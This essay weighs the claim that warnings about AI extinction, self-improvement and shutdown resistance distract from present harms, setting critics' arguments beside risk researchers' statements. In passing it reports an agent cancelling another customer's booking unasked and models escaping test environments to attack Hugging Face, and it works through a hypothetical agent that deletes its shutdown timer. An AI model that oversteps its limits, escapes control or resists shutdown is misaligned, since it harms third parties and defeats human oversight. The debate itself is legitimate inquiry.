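# Is talk of emergent abilities, self-improving AI and shutdown resistance a smokescreen? The dispute and the evidence

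## What is being disputed, and how the dispute began

Many people who build AI systems publicly warn that humans could lose control of the technology, and some of them think it could kill everyone. Some scholars, journalists and campaigners call such talk a smokescreen. The smokescreen claim is that talk of future machine power is false or inflated, that people spread it for gain, and that it hides present harms. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests, sexual deepfakes and the exploitation of data workers, who are badly paid to label and filter the material from which AI systems learn.

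Present-harms critics make the smokescreen claim on behalf of people harmed by AI today. Risk researchers, on the other side, hold that advanced AI could escape human control and that this deserves work now. They worry mainly about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future.

### What the warnings are about

Nearly all of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In the first stage of making one, called pretraining, engineers have a program repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous body of text, and they adjust billions of internal numbers so that the guesses improve. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. A "larger" model has more internal numbers, and has usually been trained with more text and computing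 power.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it is given a browser or a command line and can pursue a task over many steps. The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026) gives a small example from Australia, where a user asked an agent to get him into a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and, without being told to, reportedly cancelled another customer's reservation while trying to move him up the waitlist.

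Three ideas about such systems draw most of the critics' fire.

An emergent ability is an ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that small models' results do not predict it. Suppose a developer asks a series of models, each bigger than the last, to split a restaurant bill seven ways. The small ones get it wrong every time, the middling ones get it wrong every time, and the biggest gets it right. Anyone who had plotted the early scores would have drawn a flat line at zero and expected more of the same. Bill-splitting is harmless, but if abilities can turn up unannounced then so can dangerous ones. (Whether abilities really jump like this, or only seem to because of how researchers score the tests, is itself in dispute.)

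Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A machinist who uses her lathe to make parts for a more accurate lathe, and then uses that one to make a better one, runs a slow version of the same loop, but she stays in charge of it. The warnings concern a loop that needs people less and less and eventually runs faster than anyone can check. A partial version is already a selling point. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share offering, told American regulators of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

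Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which an AI system prevents or delays being switched off. For example, an office agent might have five hundred invoices to send overnight on a computer that a technician has set to power down at midnight. If the agent finds this setting, it might delete the setting so that it can finish the job. It doesn't need to fear death or want anything in the human sense to do this, because it can't send the invoices once the computer is off. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* similarly argues that a system with a goal might try to stop people from switching it off if shutdown would interfere with that goal.

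The most dire warnings combine the three claims into one scenario, in which an AI system improves itself until humans can no longer supervise it, gains abilities nobody predicted, and cannot be turned off. But each claim can be judged separately. Someone can think emergent abilities are an artifact of how abilities are measured and still worry about self-improvement, or accept that AI agents sometimes avoid being shut down and doubt that it matters much.

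### Three questions inside one accusation

"Smokescreen" covers at least three allegations, and people who argue about it tend to shift between them. The truth question is whether AI systems show the abilities and behaviour that the warnings describe. The motive question is whether the people giving the warnings believe them or use them for commercial or political gain. The attention question is whether the warnings take concern, money or law away from present harms.

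Whether someone believes a claim about AI is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose a safety researcher misreads her company's test logs and sincerely warns newspapers that its new model sabotaged its own off switch, when the switch was simply broken. A sales director at another firm might tell legislators that his company's model can design its own successor. He thinks this is nonsense, but says it because it sounds impressive and a share offering is coming. He doesn't know that his company's engineers got the model to do exactly that last week.

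Neither warning determines what legislators do next. They might shelve a bill on sexual deepfakes to make time for hearings on AI systems that design other AI systems. Or, having thought about AI for the first time, they might hold the hearings and pass the deepfake bill too.

The three questions need different evidence. Experiments and incident records help show whether the claims are true. To judge motive, one would look at what people say in private, where they put their money and what they lobby for. To judge how the warnings affected attention, one would compare what newspapers, funders and parliaments did with what they would have done without the warnings.

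The answers depend on each other a little. Claims by a speaker with a financial stake need more checking, particularly when outsiders cannot inspect the system he is describing. If a danger is real, some shift of attention towards it is justified, so a critic has to show both that attention shifted and that the shift was misplaced. Sincere belief and gain can also go together, as when a founder fears her product and finds that saying so helps to sell it.

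### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the pause letter

The dispute in its present form began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a March 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It argued that ever larger language models created problems their makers were neglecting, including energy use and the prejudices in web text. It also argued that these models string words together statistically without understanding them, which is why the title calls them parrots. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru had helped lead Google's AI ethics team and left the company a few months before the paper was published, after a disagreement over the draft. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The dangers described in the paper came from systems that companies were already building and did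 not include human extinction.

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The letter raised both kinds of worry, listing propaganda and lost jobs alongside human obsolescence and loss of control over civilisation. It even cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support.

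Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on that paper rejected the letter. In a reply that DAIR published and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" were real and present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In their view, the signatories' talk of what machines might come to do excused the companies.

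The laboratories did not pause.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. More than 350 people initially signed it, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and many professors who had no AI company to promote.

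Because executives had signed the statement, critics were bound to question their motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". But critics raised different objections that week, several of which appear in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, disputed the extinction claim itself, calling it "BS". Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, complained that the signatories would never sign a similar document about harms their companies were already causing, an objection about attention and, by implication, character. The tech writer Robert Bateman noted that Altman had talked a few weeks earlier about leaving the European market over proposed transparency rules, and advised people not to take such statements seriously. In an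 essay, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff accused the signatories of bluffing, but he then told Popular Science by email that most of them "mean well".

Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Risk researchers have used the same argument ever since. He denied that people need to choose between addressing present harms and future risks, but left open whether the public and legislators, who have limited time, end up choosing anyway.

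### September 2026

By the summer of 2026, people giving these warnings could cite incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* recounts.

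On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI well beyond the most capable humans.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

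Coxon anticipated the objection that such warnings are marketing. In posts reproduced in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he said, senior people toned down their fears for the press. He thought many at OpenAI kept building AI because they had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff kept building it because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

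His former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him the same week. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" when asked about it on British television.

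The number travelled further than its qualifications. Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that what worried him was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon drew the same line on CNN: current models might hack into something and do a lot of damage, he said in remarks that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* carries, but "Right now there's no risk of extinction." The two men were not making quite the same forecast, either. Coxon was reporting what colleagues thought possible by 2030, and Hubinger was putting odds on a period that runs to 2036. (Mark O'Connell, in The Irish Times, gives the 10% as Coxon's. It was Hubinger's.)

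These posts offer some evidence that the researchers' concern is sincere, but much less that it is correct. Coxon had given up his job, and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, backed him up, adding that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. But Hubinger did not derive his figure from a published model or say how the killing would happen. *Anthropic-chefen*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gets this about right. It describes the figure as a personal guess, not a measurement, but one that is hard to dismiss as marketing because Hubinger's job is to solve the problem and he was admitting that he has not.

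Many people still dismissed it as marketing, or came close. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the talk could be publicity ahead of those sales. O'Connell thought it obvious that apocalyptic ideas helped the industry attract capital, since a product that could end the world could presumably also make its investors very rich. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a theory that points the other way, that the calls for a slowdown came from a wish to rein in ruinous spending. Since financial motives have been used to explain both attracting investment and fending it off, either explanation needs independent evidence.

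The more careful critics did not accuse anyone of lying. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat does, so the extinction story is fantasy. But he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe it "in good faith". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that whatever the executives think, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms.

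She then returns to motive, calling it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk joined the call for a slowdown just as public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. They did join then, but that was also within days of Coxon's resignation and a couple of months after the break-ins, so the timing fits honest alarm equally well.

In November the charge of bad faith came from a new source. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei had signed in 2023, published a statement against the company. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 people signed it. They charged that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Max Tegmark, co-founder of the institute behind the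 pause letter, said that the company's leaders spoke of extinction in public while boasting to prospective investors that recursive self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". Tegmark thinks the danger is real and objects that Anthropic behaves as though it were not.

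## The case that the warnings hide present harms

Unlike Tegmark, the present-harms critics start with people whom AI systems have already hurt, and they ask why those people get so much less attention than a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They present a record of injuries and four arguments about why talk of extinction makes the injuries easier to ignore.

### Harms already on record

In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in Scientific American in August 2023, Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR, and Emily Bender list harms that include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and the repetitive and often traumatic work of labelling data. They give no figures. In December 2025, Branch (2025), of the consumer group Public Citizen, told a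 House of Representatives committee that harms of this kind were "no longer speculative". Court files or published counts now exist for several of them.

Of these present harms, wrongful arrest is the easiest to trace to a particular victim. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his old driving-licence photograph to poor footage of a man stealing watches. They held him for about thirty hours. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop its officers from arresting anyone based on a face-recognition match alone. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. There may be more, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

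The problem with sexual deepfakes is their volume. Around the start of January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was undressing real women in photographs at users' request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group is hardly neutral, since Musk's company X had once sued it. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, Grok would still have made 30,000 such images in that time.

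The evidence on chatbots and self-harm is harder to interpret. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI character. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. The estimate doesn't distinguish people the chatbot harmed from people it helped.

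The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in January 2023 that data workers in Kenya had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. These figures cover one contractor several years ago and are not an industry average.

Some critics also point to the use of AI in war. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and other automated systems to track them to their family homes. *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, cites a Bloomberg report about the missile strikes that killed 156 people at a school in Minab, Iran. According to that report, major factors included outdated intelligence about the site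 and the Pentagon's overreliance on AI, specifically Palantir's Maven system. The American government has not accepted responsibility for the strikes.

No machine in any of these cases escaped human control. A detective trusted a match, and officers worked from a list.

But the record supports the smokescreen claim better in some cases than in others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not make the software that led police to Williams, so they had no stake in hiding his arrest. The claim is stronger when the company giving the warning also faces blame for the harm. OpenAI was the customer for the Kenyan labelling work, and the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued it in August 2025 over his suicide. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, and his company made Grok.

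### Fear as advertising

A product that might destroy humanity must be extraordinary, and investors, customers and governments pay for extraordinary products. So a company's warning of extinction helps to sell the product it warns about, whether or not the warning is true and whether or not the speaker intends the effect.

Bender put this briefly in a thread of posts in November 2023: "AI doomerism is also #AIhype." Reuters had just reported, citing two unnamed people, that researchers at OpenAI had written to their board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. In her view, talk of machines turning on humanity was unscientific nonsense that also served to make the software look powerful, "even magically so". Later in the thread, though, she wrote that the company was full of people who "actually believe" they are creating thinking machines.

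The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, also addresses only the effects of such talk. It mainly criticises the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The Institute argues that this promise keeps investors funding data centres in the hope of a breakthrough that is always said to be close. It says arguments about existential risk "often have the same effect", since they too present flawed systems as all-powerful, and that they encourage the idea of a race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. The Institute compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it.

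Timnit Gebru goes further and alleges intent. In November 2026 she told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that she hears a "coded message" in the warnings, that the technology brings utopia if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were turning up this rhetoric because of their coming share offerings and the defence contracts they wanted, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell shares at all. Anthropic sold shares two weeks later, as Zvi noted that day in *AI #195*.

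Bender's language has moved closer to Gebru's. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her remarks to the BBC that May, in which she said the companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour.

Showing that a warning helps sell a product does not show that the warning is false. A skull and crossbones might help a firm sell rat poison, and the poison would still kill. Bender therefore needs a second premise, that the systems are much less capable than the warnings suggest. In their article, she and Hanna argue for it by comparing language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers to questions. In the 2023 thread, she mocked the supposed breakthrough because all it could reportedly do was grade-school mathematics, which a solar-powered calculator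 does more reliably.

That premise is harder to defend three years later. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an Argentine article whose headline calls the apocalyptic talk a smokescreen, reports Gebru's complaint that OpenAI now uses advances in complex mathematics to impress people who can't assess them. She may be right about why OpenAI publicises the results. But she earlier mocked the systems' school sums, so objecting now to the publicity for advanced mathematics partly concedes that they can do more.

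Bender makes a subtler version of the point, which still holds despite this. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, whose writers needed one attractive label for a collection of unrelated problems. People still use it for separate systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs and write text, and the shared name makes them sound like a single thing that can learn anything. A police chief who has read that "AI" does advanced mathematics may therefore expect too much of "AI" that compares faces, and someone like Williams could go to jail as a result.

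### Whose fault it is when a machine has a will

The second argument concerns blame. People hold an agent responsible for what it chooses to do, and warnings about AI systems that scheme, resist or decide to wipe out humanity describe the system as the agent. So the more the public thinks of AI this way, the less it blames the people who built, sold and switched on the system.

Gebru, quoted in She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored*, argues that once people credit AI with great power and a will of its own, "we are asking the machine to be ethical". NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) reports that she also compares AI to a bridge to argue that responsibility stays with humans. After a bridge collapses, investigators ask who designed it and who signed off the inspection, not what the bridge wanted. Richard Seymour, quoted in The Nation, adds that attributing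 human agency to machinery "is always a political act" because it obscures the fact that the purposes in any technology are human.

Gebru and Seymour describe a habit of speech, and neither has to assume that anyone adopted it to deceive. Still, some companies have tried something similar in court. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. In the Garcia case, Character.AI asked the judge to treat its chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and she declined to do so at that stage.

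Those rulings support the critics' worry, since they show that a company facing a bill of a few hundred dollars will blame its software. They also weaken the critics' case, because the excuse failed and Air Canada didn't need talk of extinction to come up with it.

It also matters who is giving the warning. Jacob Coxon's posts directly blamed OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing both of gambling with people's lives. A machine's unpredictability doesn't excuse the person who releases it, just as a tiger's owner is still liable for what the tiger does on its own. The second argument is strongest against sentences such as "AI could kill us all" when the person saying them runs an AI company and doesn't mention his own role.

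### Waiting for a threat to everyone

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and is now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe, while extinction would also reach the richest and safest people alive. She considers it wrong for society to treat AI as an emergency only when it threatens everyone, because that means deciding that the threats to more vulnerable people didn't matter until the richest and safest shared them.

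Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker's interview with the magazine Slate. Whittaker allows that people who make existential arguments may never say out loud that we should wait for a universal threat, but she calls this "the structure of that argument". In her view, waiting is another way of doing nothing while present harms continue.

Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. By that standard, a disaster that killed a billion poor people would rank below one that might kill everyone, including him. But Musk said this years before he had a chatbot to sell, which counts somewhat against Gebru's theory that such fears are salesmanship.

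The group Whittaker has in mind is large. The host of CXOTalk's podcast *AI Inequality EXPOSED* cites *Inescapable AI*, a report by the founder of the campaign group TechTonic Justice. The report finds that algorithms now help decide basic matters in the lives of 92 million Americans, such as health care, housing, jobs and government benefits. That figure counts everyone subject to such decisions, not just the people they wronged, and the report's "algorithms" include far more than language models.

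In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, identify where the formal version of the existential-risk argument discounts present harms. They criticize longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of what people do now should dominate their decisions. Longtermists often compare options by expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability.

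Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then counts as saving a million lives, because a trillion times one millionth is a million. A project certain to keep ten thousand innocent people out of jail counts for far less. If the assumed future population is a thousand trillion, an extinction project a thousand times less likely to work counts for just as much as the first. No present harm can win under this method, because the number of imagined future people can always be raised enough to outweigh everyone alive today.

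Müller and Spielkamp object to both numbers in the multiplication. The probability comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, not from observed frequencies. They argue that rights don't belong in the sum, since a benefit to one person does not cancel a violation of another's dignity. They also think the method favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Violations of human rights could erode democracies, which would then fail to cooperate when a real catastrophe came. They consider that route to collapse about as plausible as a rogue AI, but longtermists give it much less attention.

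Their paper opens by accepting that long-term risk deserves serious attention. They also accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they say this is prevented because one framework is built to override the other.

That objection works well against arguments that rest on tiny probabilities and huge future populations, but it is much weaker against Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive means 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations, and most of those people are not privileged. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute Hubinger's estimate. Müller and Spielkamp can do so, because it is exactly the kind of personal judgement they distrust, but that moves the argument from whose suffering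 counts to whether the danger is real.

### Making documented harm look small to lawmakers

Legislators have little time and compare problems by size. A proven harm such as a wrongful arrest, even when well documented, seems minor next to the speculative risk of extinction, so it moves down their list. And if the danger is as strange and technical as the companies describe, the companies are the obvious source of advice, which puts the industry in charge of the issues that remain.

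*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), is the fullest statement of this case. Kayser-Bril contrasts the AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because scientific findings about smoking might lead the government to curb it. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the standard reply of threatened industries. Experts for Meta and YouTube were still using it in March 2026, in a trial over whether the companies had designed addictive products.

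Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives announce future dangers from their product far greater than anything anyone had accused them of, so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor by comparison. Even the nuclear industry never tried this, and always minimised the risk of an accident.

He alleges intent, but only in the form of opportunism. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, then drops it and argues instead that the executives "saw the power" of the narrative and pushed ahead. He suspects that politicians and journalists found the narrative easier to relate to than statistical bias.

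Parts of his evidence are shaky. He cites as evidence that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it, but most of the people who signed that letter had no AI laboratory to pause. He says Musk used the same trick in 2013 by promoting the hyperloop, a scheme for sending capsules through tubes, to block California's high-speed railway, but California started building the railway in 2015. He also writes that government documents from before official attitudes changed, such as American ones from 2016, never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. The White House's October 2016 report did discuss machines that might drive humans extinct. However, it concluded that the idea should have little influence on current policy, so his larger point about how much official attitudes have changed holds up.

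The contrast with tobacco can also be read another way. If no industry in a century of defending dangerous products has found it useful to exaggerate how deadly those products are, AI executives may have discovered a new strategy, or they may believe their own warnings.

Kayser-Bril's best example of the shift is Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. In a speech in September 2023, she repeated the words of the extinction statement and a few seconds later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. He adds that she went on to press for a weaker AI Act, but he doesn't show that one led to the other. Bender and Hanna saw a similar pattern in Washington. Their podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (2023) contrasts that year's alarm over "p(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, with privacy laws that were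 already overdue.

Gebru calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself. She made the charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), shortly after winning a Right Livelihood Award. She says Musk, Altman and Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. This is a claim about their intent. Her charge was timely because Trump and a group of technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House two days earlier, as Goodman (2026) recounts in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

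But Gebru also complains, in MDZ, that politicians legislate from press releases, and that Senator Bernie Sanders is ever quicker to follow a technical announcement with a bill. If the warnings are meant to avoid regulation, hasty bills from a left-wing senator are an odd result. Her two complaints are compatible if she means that Congress is regulating the wrong thing. In that case, laws about hypothetical machines help the companies more than having no law would, because such laws leave their actual products alone. Müller and Spielkamp explain why a company would be comfortable with this focus. Either superintelligence stays under control and profits are safe, or it doesn't and nobody is left to care about profits. A lawsuit over a teenager's death, by contrast, can threaten profits now.

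Gebru has since applied the same reasoning to national security. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her telling CNN that the conversation keeps shifting to autonomous machines and rivalry between states, while algorithmic discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies get less attention. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes the related argument that the spectre of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also objects that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

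The AI Now Institute gives the most concrete account of who loses a place in that discussion. For a decade, nurses have asked for a say in how hospitals use AI on their patients, and parents have fought face recognition in classrooms. They could claim expertise because the debate was about what happens on hospital wards and in schools. When the debate turns to surviving a superintelligence, nurses have no more standing than anyone else, while the people who build the models have a great deal.

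## The same charge from technical sceptics and from opponents of regulation

Most of the present-harms critics are on the political left, but conservatives make a very similar complaint. *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026), a column on the American conservative site PJ Media, claims that talk of doom advertises the technology to investors, helps the leading companies shut out rivals, and shields them from legal liability when people misuse their models. Gebru could agree with much of that, but she would be less comfortable with the column's suggestion that Bernie Sanders and Barack Obama joined the call for regulation as part of a publicity campaign.

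Some of the new accusers are technical sceptics, who doubt that current methods can produce the machines the warnings describe. Others oppose regulation and think companies spread fear to get rules that would hurt their competitors. A few people hold both views.

### Doubts about the machines

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, responded to the September 2026 warnings from Anthropic's staff a day after they appeared. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He considers recursive self-improvement an old futurist trope that lets people skip the technical details, since the models will supposedly work those out for themselves.

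But Newport writes that the more he talks to people connected to the companies, the more he believes their faith in superintelligence is real. He blames that faith for the attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI took a common kind of agent, removed its restrictions, added dangerous features and let many copies loose because the company badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one finishes the course without crashing. He expects more "cyber mayhem" but not extinction. He wants someone to intervene against the companies building very large language models, while other AI research continues.

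Newport's confidence about what language models can't do is hard to justify when their results change so fast. A reader replied under his article that the best models had gone from failing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, to solving it within the year. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September on its standard set-up. OpenAI's model scored 99.9% that September with extra software that OpenAI designed. Solving puzzle games is far from superintelligence, so Newport may still be right, but his estimate of "many, many key technical innovations" is also a guess.

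Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticised the 2023 pause letter for dwelling on science-fiction dangers and ignoring real ones. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that even if models keep improving, the effects can take decades to arrive, because companies must turn new methods into products, and people must adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They therefore oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies, and would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

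Their later writing narrows the disagreement. In November 2025, they issued a joint statement with the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon, and that nobody had yet solved alignment. The remaining dispute is mostly about timing and how much warning people would get.

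However, slow adoption delays only the uses that people choose. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test, before any hospital or factory had decided to rely on them.

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (a 2023 essay for Noema magazine), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that superintelligence arrives and ask how it would wipe people out. They write that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing the environment. AI doesn't compete with humans for resources, they argue, because humans supply them. A machine that killed everyone would lose the people who mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. To manage without them it would need a fully automated economy, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. It could kill huge numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction, but only if it controlled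 them. They call each of these steps a checkpoint, at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

They concede that extinction is "not an impossibility", but they object to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war, because governments can pass only so many laws a year. They also worry that the wrong laws would do damage. Limits on publishing models might make sense against a runaway AI, but could make companies less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so people in the industry don't all agree about extinction.

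A checkpoint works only if somebody notices it and is willing to stop. The L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the swarm that attacked Hugging Face only after it had escaped. The Noema argument is also weaker against permanent loss of human control, because a system could depend on human workers and still give them orders.

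Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the idea of AGI altogether. In *The Myth of AGI*, he says it rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become general without limit, that machines will acquire human desires such as self-preservation, and that enough calculating ability brings unlimited physical power. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI through the laws and agencies that already deal with them. His point about self-preservation answers people who imagine a machine afraid of death, but it doesn't address the worry that an agent might delete a shutdown timer so that it can finish a task such as sending invoices.

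El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, links these technical doubts most directly to the charge of distraction. He examines *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both predict that AI will improve itself into superintelligence and then pursue goals lethal to humans. El Louadi finds no recorded example of this up to November 2025. He writes that gains in self-improvement experiments levelled off after a cycle or two, and that humans thought of every major design advance. He concludes that the extinction story is "an ideological distraction" from a few companies' control of computing power and personal data.

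El Louadi's two main charts support less than he claims. One shows the models' error rate falling smoothly, without the sudden acceleration that self-improvement might cause. But the errors were not measured. He calculated them from the growth in computing power, using a formula in which more computing power always reduces error smoothly, so the line would have been smooth whatever the models did. The other chart compares rising research spending, from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion, with shrinking gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But by 2025 the best models were scoring around 90%, so a 16-point gain was no longer possible.

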